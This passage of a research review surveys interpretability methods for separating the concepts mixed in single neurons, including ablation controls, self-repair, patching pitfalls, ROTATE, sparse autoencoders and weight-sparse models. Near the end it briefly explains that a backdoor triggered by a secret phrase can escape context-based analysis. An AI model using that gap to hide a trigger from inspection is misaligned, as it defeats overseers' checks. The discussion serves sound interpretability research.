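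The advantage did not hold in every layer. In GPT-2's tenth layer, silencing whole neurons for one emotion lowered performance on the other emotions by 8 points, while silencing ranges lowered it by 40. Silencing ranges also reduced performance on the target emotion twice as much as silencing whole neurons did.

Part of the benefit may also arise simply because silencing a range changes fewer activations on other texts, which would reduce the damage even if the range had nothing to do with the concept. A control would silence the same neurons equally often on the other texts, but at random.

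Activation ranges can't show that two circuits are separate. For example, a neuron for money might activate strongly in financial news and weakly in reports of football transfers. Its activation ranges would then differ between the two contexts even though both use the same circuit.

### Controls

Silencing any very active neuron may disturb the network, so it makes sense to compare the neuron under study with random neurons from the same layer that are active about as often and as strongly. Ait Hou and Hwa included random neurons in their ablations for word meanings. If silencing the neuron under study produces a larger gap between the effects on the two contexts than silencing any of 99 matched neurons, the probability of this happening by chance is about 1 in 100. A cut connection should be compared with other connections that make a similar contribution.

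The size of the change also has to match between contexts. If a neuron's activation is 5 in one context and 1 in the other, setting it to zero changes it five times as much in the first. The neuron could then look specific to the first context just because it is more active there.

Mean ablation, which replaces the activation with its average, often disturbs the network less than zero ablation, which replaces it with zero. Zero ablation tests whether the network depends on the neuron's output at all, while mean ablation tests whether it depends on that output varying across the chosen inputs. Suppose the average for N1 comes from equal numbers of cat, car and boat images, so it is 2/3. On a cat image, the cat readout falls only to 2/3. On a boat image, where N1 is normally 0, the replacement raises N1 to 2/3, so the boat readout falls to 1/3 and the car readout rises to 2/3. If the average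 comes from cat and car images alone, it is 1, and the replacement has no effect on those images.

Mean ablation can do more damage than zeroing. When Haider and colleagues replaced whole neurons in Llama with their average activations on Wikipedia, perplexity on encyclopedia topics rose by 7.4 to 8.8, compared with 5.2 for zeroing. When they intervened on activation ranges instead of whole neurons, it rose by less than 0.7.

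Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on a common scale. They pair each true statement with a false one that differs only in the fact asserted, and define the dose as

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

where a is the neuron's activation on the statement, a′ its activation on the partner, m the midpoint between them and v the replacement value. A dose of 1 changes nothing, 0 puts the neuron at the midpoint, and −1 gives it the partner's value.

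Suppose the neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of 2(2 − 0)/(1 − 3) = −2, which goes well past the partner's value. On the false statement, the same replacement gives a dose of +2 and moves the neuron further from its value on the true statement, which increases the difference the ablation was supposed to remove. When comparing two roles of a neuron, it is therefore better to use the same dose in both contexts than the same replacement value.

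Finally, the test should use new contexts. For finer concepts such as pronouns and punctuation, Haider and colleagues chose neurons and ranges using 400 examples and tested them on 100 others. Silencing the ranges for the question mark lowered the score by 89 points on question marks and 9 points on other punctuation. Silencing whole neurons lowered it by 94 and 23 points, respectively.

### Later layers can hide a neuron's role

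An ablation can have a small effect because later parts of the network compensate for it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers from Chinchilla 7B while it recalled facts, and found that another attention layer then contributed more. This happened even though Chinchilla was trained without dropout, a training technique that randomly switches units off and that earlier researchers had suspected was the cause.

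In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads and found similar compensation across model families and sizes. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes exceeding the head's original effect. They traced part of it to the final normalisation step and part to small sets of neurons.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the later units already counteract the neuron in the intact model and stop when it is ablated, rather than switching on in response to damage. Suppose a neuron adds 3 to the score for the right answer and a later neuron responds by subtracting 1, for a net contribution of 2. Ablating the first neuron removes the 3, but the later neuron also stops subtracting 1, so the score falls by only 2.

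To test this, Ahmad and colleagues studied four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the effect on the verdict. They changed these neurons by different doses and measured the contributions of 81 later units. If the later units were emergency backups, their contributions should stay flat until the signal weakened enough, then rise. Instead, the contributions of 68 units changed roughly linearly with the dose. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at two others with a typical error of 9 per cent of each unit's range.

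Of the 68 units, 52 opposed the original neurons and 16 reinforced them. This ratio may not apply to other units, because Ahmad and colleagues selected units that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. But *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that corrections between layers also occur during normal operation, several times on nearly every token.

Compensation by later neurons can make a shared neuron look specific to one role. Suppose the shared neuron adds 3 to the right answer's score in both contexts, but in the second context a later neuron responds by subtracting 2. Ablating the shared neuron then lowers the score by 3 in the first context but only by 1 in the second, because the later neuron no longer subtracts 2. Repeating the ablation with the later neurons held at their original activations would lower the score by 3 in both contexts.

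### Patching can create a role that the network does not use

When a single neuron's roles are hard to separate, a researcher may instead look for a direction, a weighted combination of neurons, that carries just one role. Distributed alignment search (DAS) adjusts the weights in this combination until copying the direction's value from one input to another, called patching, changes the network's answer as intended. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this can succeed with a direction the network does not normally use.

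Their toy network copies its input x to two hidden units, h₁ and h₃, and keeps h₂ at 0. Its output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. h₁ varies with the input but has no connection to the output. h₂ is dormant, meaning it could change the output but never varies. Only h₃ carries information from the input to the output.

An input of 1 gives hidden units (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Patching the first from the second along the direction that weights h₁ and h₂ equally adds 2 to each of them, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had copied h₃. This happens because the patch uses the variation in the disconnected unit, h₁, to activate the dormant one, h₂.

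Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the IOI task by patching between sentences that list the two names in opposite orders. The first column of numbers shows how much of the preference for the correct name the patch removed, so 100 per cent means no preference remained on average.

| Patched | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| all neurons in one MLP | −8% | 0% |
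| DAS direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| same direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the MLP had a much larger effect than the whole MLP, and most of that effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot reach the output. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect without the part that the main mover heads cannot read. The test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates, so the result was not simply overfitting. DAS found an effective direction even after the MLP's weights were replaced with random numbers, which suggests the effect doesn't depend on anything the MLP has learned.

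Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that a genuine representation can have a disconnected part, because natural activations vary in disconnected directions too. They also regard changing only 4.2 per cent of answers as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial shift matters because several components often contribute to one answer. In a separate experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that such a direction may not work for any other fact.

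Wu and colleagues also argue that h₃, the correct direction in the toy network, fails the test. They remove the disconnected part of h₃ and calculate that the patch then gives 1.8 instead of 5. But they don't rescale the remaining part to length 1, which Makelov and colleagues' definition of patching requires. After rescaling, the output is 5 and h₃ passes. The misleading direction also passes, because the toy network has a single output and any patch along the connected part replaces that output completely. The toy network therefore shows how a dormant pathway can become active, but it can't show whether the test is reliable in a real MLP, which has hundreds of outputs.

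Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, generalise the problem to hidden pathways, which are inactive on natural inputs in a given context but affect behaviour under an intervention. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models, so they knew which interventions relied on them. On a pronoun task, the distance between the patched activations and nearby natural ones was worse than chance at identifying successful interventions that relied on a planted pathway.

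A better test restricts each later neuron to its normal range for the same answer, then checks how much of the effect remains. The test worked well when a pathway pushed single neurons outside their usual ranges, but it was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models relied on neurons taking values outside their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 per cent for one set of interventions on subject-verb agreement, where DAS had to avoid both the direction found by an ordinary search and the directions in which the activations vary most. A researcher who removes one role's direction and searches what is left for a second role faces a similar risk of relying on values outside the normal ranges.

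## Separating concepts without tracing circuits

Splitting a neuron by context requires computing an attribution for every input. Several other methods separate concepts without tracing circuits, by clustering a layer's activations, decomposing the neuron's weights, replacing the neurons with learned features, or training a different kind of network.

### Directions and regions in a layer's activations

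A concept vector is a direction in a layer's activations that represents one concept. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) replace a single neuron in the image classifier Inception V3 with several concept vectors. They take the 100 images that activate the neuron most and cluster them by the activations of all 2,048 neurons in the layer. The user sets how far apart two groups must be to stay separate, which determines the number of clusters. After removing outliers and clusters of fewer than five images, they average the activations in each remaining cluster and scale the result to length 1 to get a concept vector.

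Neuron 35 responded to apples and to sports, and the method gave one vector for each. Neuron 1 responded to underwater scenes. Its images split into scuba divers and other scenes with a short distance setting, but stayed together with a longer one. Eight people checked concepts from the first eight neurons. They always picked out the image that belonged to a different concept, and agreed with the proposed labels in 97 per cent of cases.

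Clustering by the whole layer picks up things in the image that don't affect the neuron, a weakness PURE was designed to avoid. The average of a cluster may also fail to be selective. In the toy network, cat images have activations (1, 0), so the concept vector for cats is N1. A car image, at (1, 1), has a projection of 1 on this vector, the same as a cat image. Cosine similarity distinguishes them, at 0.71 for the car and 1 for the cat.

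The meaning of a direction can also depend on the strength of the activation. A cat of strength 2 gives the toy network activations of (2, 0), in the same direction as an ordinary cat, but the car readout is 2 + 0 − 1 = 1, so the car readout turns on too. Black, Sharkey and colleagues raised this problem in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* and proposed regions of activation space as the units of meaning. Each later ReLU neuron is on for some activations and off for others, and the boundaries between on and off divide the space into regions called polytopes. Within a polytope, the later layers apply the same linear formula to every point. A code listing which later neurons are on identifies the polytope. For the cat, car and boat readouts, the ordinary cat has the code 1, 0, 0 and the stronger cat has 1, 1, 0.

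When Black and colleagues clustered activations from InceptionV1 and GPT-2, most clusters had a single meaning, such as one kind of animal or strings of DNA. Clustering the codes alone also grouped inputs by meaning. But they also used a standard factorisation method to find 64 directions in one layer of GPT-2, and these were largely monosemantic too. The experiments therefore don't show that regions separate concepts better than well-chosen directions. Regions are also harder to use, because their number grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

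### ROTATE: splitting a neuron's weights

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduces ROTATE, a method that splits a neuron using its weight vectors, without running the model. The gate and up weights determine what activates the neuron, and the output weights determine what it adds to the residual stream. Multiplying any of these vectors by the unembedding matrix, which the model normally uses to compute its logits, gives a score for each token in the vocabulary.

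ROTATE measures how far a few tokens stand out from the rest by the kurtosis of these scores:

Kurt(z) = average of ((zᵢ − μ)/σ)⁴ − 3

where zᵢ is the score of token i, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of all the scores. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 0. These are the values for a vocabulary of 100 tokens:

| Scores | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| "loan" 1, all others 0 | 95 |
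| "loan" and "otter" 1, all others 0 | 45 |
| five words about money 1, all others 0 | 15 |
| half the tokens 1, the other half −1 | −2 |

Raising the kurtosis therefore favours separating "loan" from "otter". But the five money words score lower than this unrelated pair, so kurtosis measures how few tokens stand out, not whether they are related. In practice, though, it does seem to track meaning. Avrahamy and colleagues compared random neurons with neurons from the same layers that earlier researchers had tied to single concepts. The median concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90 per cent of the random ones in Llama-2-7B, and 95 per cent in OLMo-7B.

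ROTATE turns the weight vector w into a new vector v that minimises

L = −λ log(1 + Kurt(vU)) + 1 − cos(v, w)

where U is the unembedding matrix and λ sets the importance of kurtosis. The second part of the loss keeps v close to the original neuron. If λ is 0.3, raising the kurtosis from 45 to 95 lowers the first part by 0.3 × log(96/46), or about 0.22. The change is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.22 in cosine similarity.

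The result is called a vocabulary channel. ROTATE then masks the tokens with the most extreme scores and starts again from w, 50 times in all. Without the mask, nearly every run found the same channel again, and after 20 runs the channels accounted for only 19 per cent of the length of w, compared with 78 per cent with the mask.

Avrahamy and colleagues tested the channels on 100 neurons in each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Llama-3.1-8B. Their two measures, faithfulness and completeness, have the same names as the measures for circuits but are different tests. Faithfulness is the share of channels for which new texts written to fit the channel's description activate the neuron significantly more than neutral texts do. To measure completeness, they gave a language model a text that activates the neuron and had it pick the matching channel's description from five.

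| Measure | ROTATE | Sparse autoencoder features | Random channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.46–0.71 | 0.33–0.49 | 0.17–0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.49–0.60 | 0.36–0.49 | 0.20 |

ROTATE did better in every layer, although 29 to 54 per cent of its channels still failed the first test. The comparison does not show which method is better in general, because the autoencoders were trained to reconstruct the residual stream, and the researchers picked the features that best aligned with each neuron's weights.

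To remove a channel with direction v, they subtracted the component along v from the gate's weight vector w, giving w − (w·v)v. The neuron's gate value fell close to zero on texts assigned to that channel and barely changed on other texts. This result follows partly from the design, because they had assigned each text to the channel with the largest dot product v·x, where x is the residual stream. Removing a channel lowers the gate's weighted sum by (w·v)(v·x), so a large drop is likely on that channel's texts whether or not the channel corresponds to a concept.

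The researchers inserted the output weight vector into a prompt that makes the model repeat words, then counted how many of the resulting words belonged to a given channel. Removing that channel cut the count by 87 to 90 per cent. Removing a different channel raised it by 14 to 24 per cent on average, with wide variation. The output channels are therefore separable, but they do not depend on context, because a neuron adds its whole output vector whenever it is active and all its output channels act together.

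ROTATE can find only concepts that show up in the vocabulary, so it would find nothing in a neuron that tracks a token's position, like those in OPT. In Llama, faithfulness was about 0.5 in layers 4 and 8 and 0.71 in layer 18, which fits the finding that vocabulary kurtosis is highest in middle and late layers.

The method takes only 6.7 hours on one GPU to process all 14,336 neurons in a Llama layer, and runs from different random starts found similar channels. Splitting the weights requires no text, but describing the channels does. The researchers also combined each neuron's channels into two descriptions, one for positive and one for negative activations. These did best on moderate activations, where they beat descriptions based on the strongest activations in 63 to 69 per cent of comparisons.

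### How a sparse autoencoder separates concepts

A sparse autoencoder separates the concepts of a whole layer at once. Its encoder turns the layer's activations h into a much longer list z, with one number per learned feature, and its decoder turns that list back into an estimate of h:

z = ReLU(Wₑh + b)

ĥ = W_d z

In the standard version, training minimises |h − ĥ|² + λΣzᵢ. The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises active features. Each feature's decoder pattern must have length 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the patterns, without making fewer features active.

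Suppose an autoencoder for the toy network has the patterns (1, 0) for cat, (0, 1) for boat and (0.71, 0.71) for car. It can reconstruct a car image, at (1, 1), with the car feature at 1.41 or with the cat and boat features at 1 each. Using the car feature incurs a penalty of 1.41λ, while using the other two incurs 2λ, so training favours the car feature. N1 is active for both cats and cars, but each now has its own feature. An image of a cat with a boat also produces (1, 1), so the autoencoder will still represent it as a car.

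The same preference for one feature over two causes **absorption**. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S, which may stay off for "short" because a more specific feature for "short" also represents the starting S. If the two concepts each have strength 1 and lie at right angles, the penalty is 2λ for separate features and 1.41λ for a single feature whose pattern combines them. Anyone using the first feature to detect words that start with S would miss "short".

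**Splitting** happens when a larger autoencoder divides a feature into several. A feature for "bank" in all contexts might usefully split into one for investment banks and one for river banks. It might also become a feature for the token "bank" wherever it appears. The number of features for a concept therefore depends partly on the size of the autoencoder, just as the number of virtual neurons in PURE depends on k.

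**Reconstruction error** comes partly from the penalty. For a single concept of strength 1, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. If λ is 0.2, the feature is 0.9 instead of 1. Versions that fix the number of active features avoid this shrinkage but still leave part of the activation unexplained. The errors can add up across layers. Barez and colleagues cite a test in which learned features replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model, and the top prediction matched the original on only about half of the prompts.

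The features can also depend on the random seed used in training. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half stay the same when the seed changes. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained autoencoders with versions whose encoder or decoder stays frozen at random values. The frozen versions were only modestly worse at preserving the model's predictions, and they scored just 3 to 8 per cent lower with probes on five features. Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the concepts the model uses.

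### Learned features against raw neurons

Early comparisons clearly favoured learned features over neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which first appeared in 2024, compares 100 random features from Claude 3 Sonnet with 100 random neurons. Descriptions written by another model predicted the features' activations significantly better than the neurons'.

Later work tested neurons more fairly. Arora and colleagues needed no more neurons than autoencoder features for subject-verb agreement, and they argue that new methods of this kind should always be compared against neurons as a baseline. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares neurons with transcoders, which use learned features to imitate an MLP. It treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units and keeps only the strongest few dozen per token.

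| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Preserving the model's predictions | neurons better, after training a linear correction to their output |
| Reconstructing the MLP's output | transcoders better |
| Sparse probing for concepts | neurons equal or better |
| Detecting specific word pairs | transcoders better |
| Clear meaning at the strongest activations | about equal |
| Clear meaning across the whole range | transcoders better |

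The word pairs also show how misleading a probe can be. Across 1,500 pairs, the best neuron for each pair had a near-perfect average AUC of 0.988, but the text that activated this neuron most almost never contained the pair. For transcoder features, the text with the highest activation contained the pair 75.6 per cent of the time.

Many of the learned features were near-copies of neurons. In the late layers of most models, these near-copies accounted for about half of all feature activations or more. They were also the most reproducible features. Shabalin and Piotrowski twice trained a transcoder with a million features on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, and only about 22,000 features appeared in both runs. That is close to the layer's 20,480 units, counting each neuron's two signs separately. Nearly half of the recurring features were near-copies of neurons.

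But some features did separate concepts that neurons mix. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 were active, and none was specific to red. Transcoder features, each combining two to four neurons, were more specific, and some represented only "red". For one of these neurons, the activations that coincided with the matching feature formed a separate cluster. So a learned feature can suggest how to divide a neuron's contexts, even if the neuron remains the unit of analysis.

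Learned features are most useful for weak activations and narrow concepts. For strong activations, they add little to raw neurons, which need no training and are the same every time.

### Training a network with few connections

The methods so far try to separate concepts after training. Another option is to train a network in a way that makes it less likely to mix them. The toy network saves a neuron by sharing, but it needs more connections, with four weights from the inputs to its two neurons and six from the neurons to the readouts. A network with one neuron per concept needs only three of each. If weights are scarce and neurons are plentiful, it is more efficient to give each concept its own neuron.

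Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models on Python code, setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. They gradually tightened this limit until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, they then searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task, replacing the activation of each unit left out with its average (mean ablation).

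On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. The quotation mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One channel detects an opening quote of either kind, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first channel to find the quote and the second to copy its type to the end of the string.

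Even these units are not fully separate. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them. Only some of its nodes have a single meaning across all the training data. In circuits for harder tasks, Gao and colleagues still found concepts spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed single weights, had a language model describe where the predictions changed, and checked each description on new text. The description held up for 15 per cent of the nonzero weights in one of Gao's models. In a pair of models with the same architecture, it held up for 9.6 per cent of weights in the sparse one and 1.5 per cent in the dense one. Sparse training helps, but most of the nonzero weights still have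 no reliable short description.

For models of a given size, making the weights sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better, but Gao and colleagues could not scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and keep the circuits readable. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. In a separate comment, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao describes the main advantage of sparse weights as certainty that the connections are sparse. A sparse autoencoder limits only how many features are active.

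Removing weights after training takes less compute but does not seem to work as well. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) examines vision transformers with most of their weights removed after training. Their circuits had fewer weights only because the whole model did, and the circuits made up at least as large a share of the model's weights as before.

The search for small circuits can also produce misleading ones. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found smaller circuits in sparse models on two of three tasks, with mixed results on the third. Drori then searched for a circuit that would answer "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. There is no reason to expect the model to do this, yet about 30 nodes were enough for over 95 per cent accuracy. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes.

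Some nodes also changed their role. One was active on male names in the full model but on female names in the extracted circuit, with the opposite sign. Someone who studied only the circuit would have assigned that node the wrong concept. Drori set the unused units to zero instead of to their averages, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. The results are a problem for the search method rather than for sparse training itself.

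Analyzing a sparse model also explains only that model. To study an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse one alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the quote-type channel in the sparse model and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output a single quote. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether the model outputs a colon or a new line.

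### What each method needs

All of these methods can separate concepts without labels, although people or language models still have to name the results. The methods differ in what else they need and in what they can be used to find out.

| Method | Data | Training | Access | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting by context | inputs from each context | none | activations and gradients | Which circuit is driving this neuron here? |
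| Concept vectors | the neuron's top inputs | none | activations of the layer | Which directions separate these inputs? |
| Polytope lens | many inputs | none | activations, including later layers | Which inputs does the network process alike? |
| ROTATE | none to split, some text to describe | a short optimisation per neuron | weights | Which tokens are the neuron's weights tied to? |
| Sparse autoencoder | a large collection of inputs | one autoencoder per layer | activations of the layer | Which concepts are active in this layer? |
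| Weight-sparse model | a full training set | a new model | the whole model | How can a network do this with few connections? |

ROTATE is a reasonable first step for a neuron in the middle or later layers of an existing language model. Its input channels suggest concepts that a sample of texts might miss. A researcher can then write contexts for each concept and trace the neuron in them. If two channels have the same upstream causes and the same effects, they are probably two groups of words for one role.

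## What separation by context cannot settle

A researcher can still be wrong about what a neuron does after choosing good contexts, tracing the neuron accurately and confirming the split by intervention. Attribution methods disagree, clustering can divide one meaning into several, and an intervention can create a role the network does not normally use. Better methods could reduce these errors, but other problems would remain.

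### Inputs that contain both concepts

PURE assigns each image to a single virtual neuron, which fails when both circuits are active. In the toy network, the contributions to N1 from the cat, car and boat inputs are (1, 0, 0) for a cat image and (0, 1, 0) for a car image, so these are the two cluster centres. An image of a cat and a car gives (1, 1, 0), which is at distance 1 from both centres. Whichever virtual neuron PURE assigns it to, half of N1's activation is left out.

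The two concepts may rarely appear in the same image. If cats and cars each appear in one image in 100, independently, only about one in 200 of the images that activate N1 contains both. The share is higher when the two concepts tend to occur together.

Soft assignment gives an image a share of every cluster instead of choosing one. In the usual version the shares add up to 1, so the image of a cat and a car gets one half of each. But a faint cat with a faint car, at (0.1, 0.1, 0), gets the same shares, so they don't show how active each circuit is. It is better to write the contributions as a sum of the centres, each with its own strength:

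(1, 1, 0) = 1 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 0)

Both circuits are now at full strength. Subtracting the cat's part from N1 lowers it from 2 to 1, and the network then detects only a car, as it should.

This works less well when the circuits reach the neuron through mostly the same inputs. Suppose the centres are (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). Contributions of (1.9, 1.9) give each circuit a strength of 1, but contributions of (2.0, 1.9) give strengths of 1.53 and 0.53, so an error of about 5% in one contribution changes each strength by about half.

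Separation by context also fails when the concepts' combined effect isn't the sum of their separate effects. If N1 were ReLU(cat + car − 0.5), a cat or a car alone would activate it at 0.5, but the two together would activate it at 1.5. The extra 0.5 exists only because both are present, so any rule for dividing it between them is a convention.

### Contexts nobody tried

Nobody can find a role that never appears in the sample. Suppose a role accounts for one in 10,000 of a neuron's activations. A random sample of n activations misses it with probability 0.9999ⁿ, so the sample size that finds it with 95 per cent probability is

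n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 30,000

If a context accounts for one in 10,000 of a neuron's activations, a random sample of 100 has only a 1 per cent chance of including it. CircuitLens needs at least three similar texts to form a cluster, so the sample would need about 63,000 activations to have a 95 per cent chance of including enough examples.

The same calculation limits what a researcher can rule out. If a role does not appear in n activations, its rate is probably below about 3/n. A role that does not appear in 30,000 activations could still occur once in 10,000, or 100,000 times in a billion. Ruling out a rate of one in a billion would take about three billion activations.

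Separating a neuron's circuits by context assumes that the sampled text resembles the text the model will process in use. If somebody trained a model to react to a secret phrase, that phrase might never occur in ordinary text, and a larger sample of such text would not help.

Barez and colleagues point out that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one, and they list verifying absence as a use of mechanistic methods. Separation by context cannot verify absence either, because it examines the network only on the inputs that someone supplies.

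The best reply is to look at the weights as well. In the toy network, the weight from the boat input to N1 is zero, so no image, including those nobody has tried, can activate N1 through a boat. Such a definite conclusion is rarely possible in a transformer, because every earlier layer can affect a neuron's input. The concepts ROTATE suggests can make a rare role easier to find, but they do not prove that there are no others.

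### Concepts spread over many neurons

Splitting a neuron by context recovers only that neuron's part of a concept's pattern. In the toy network, the car part of N1 is half of the pattern for a car, so silencing N1 turns a car into a boat. Removing the car requires removing the car parts of both N1 and N2.

Solinsky and Pakhomov give an example with three concepts and three units. At first, each concept has its own unit. A change of basis then spreads the concepts across the units without changing the network's behaviour.

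| Concept | Original pattern | New pattern |
|---|---|---|
| noun | (1, 0, 0) | (0.5, −3, 2) |
| singular | (0, 1, 0) | (1.5, 7, 4) |
| animal | (0, 0, 1) | (6, −2.5, 1) |

The first unit now contributes to all three concepts, but very unequally. It accounts for 83 per cent of the squared length of the pattern for "animal", 3 per cent for "singular" and 2 per cent for "noun". Someone who split this unit would probably find "animal" and might miss the other two. Even a perfect split would recover only a small part of the pattern for "noun".

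One remedy is to split every neuron in the layer and then group the parts that are active on the same inputs. In the toy network, this would join the car parts of N1 and N2. The resulting group is similar to a learned feature, but it consists of parts of the model's own neurons. Small parts are easy to miss, though, and the pattern may extend beyond the layer. Barez and colleagues use refusal as an example. Researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing a request, but the model may also represent refusal in other layers and components.

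### Several circuits for the same behaviour

Saying that a neuron serves the circuit for a task assumes that the task has only one circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on networks small enough to check every possibility. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

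They first ran every possible circuit on its own, with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fitted the activations. They found 45,543 interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

Starting from the algorithm instead did not solve the problem. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates and searched for neurons that behaved like those gates under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

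The median number of circuit interpretations grew quickly with network size, from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. None of the networks had exactly one interpretation. Some of these interpretations may differ very little, because adding a connection that doesn't break a working circuit makes a new circuit by this definition.

Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Large models learn many tasks, so they may have fewer explanations per task than the XOR network suggests. However, Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. That network also had only one task, so it does not show what happens when many tasks compete for the same neurons.

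Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for a circuit that could choose the right name in IOI sentences with every other connection set to zero. They then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit. Both circuits were 100 per cent accurate. They had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1 per cent.

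Across 20 such searches, 7,382 connections appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 appeared in every circuit. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against a common core. However, the 11 shared connections were over 90 per cent accurate on their own, so the circuits have much more in common than one would infer from the count. Three of the 11 were enough to reach 86.7 per cent accuracy. Removing any one of these three from the full model barely changed its accuracy, but removing any two reduced it to about 31 per cent.

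The search may also have built some of the circuits rather than found them. For example, Drori's search returned a circuit for a task that there was no reason for the model to perform.

**Groups of neurons.** Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The model has to get from the film to Simba, then from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations at the last token with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This usually made the model prefer the first step's answer ("Simba") to the final answer ("Scar").

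Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. In many cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer.

| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons changed the answer | Of these, questions with two separate subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 |

Separate subsets were more common when the correct answer's logit exceeded the alternative's by a smaller margin. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the margin was less than 4, but for only 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results.

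Simple arithmetic could explain much of this. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the lead by 1. If the lead is 4, any five neurons change the answer, and two groups of five can be completely separate. If the lead is 7, changing the answer takes eight neurons, and any two groups of eight must share at least four. A group can therefore look unique just because the lead is large.

Yavuz also found that a group of neurons can matter without carrying the information it seems to carry. On questions about capital cities, setting 12 chosen neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also changed almost nothing. The model needed their output, but that output was nearly constant and showed no sign of differing usefully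 between Paris and Stockholm. A test of a shared neuron should therefore swap activations within each context as well as between contexts.

Separation by context does not settle how to choose between circuits that reproduce the same behaviour, and preferring the smallest does not always settle it either. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), two units, A and B, copy the same input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Either unit alone reproduces the behaviour, so two circuits tie for smallest.

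Intervening on single units distinguishes the candidate circuits. If the input is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the output becomes 1. This rules out the circuit with only B, whose output would stay 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A, which leaves the circuit with both. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. The paper therefore recommends reporting all the explanations that fit the evidence instead of picking one.

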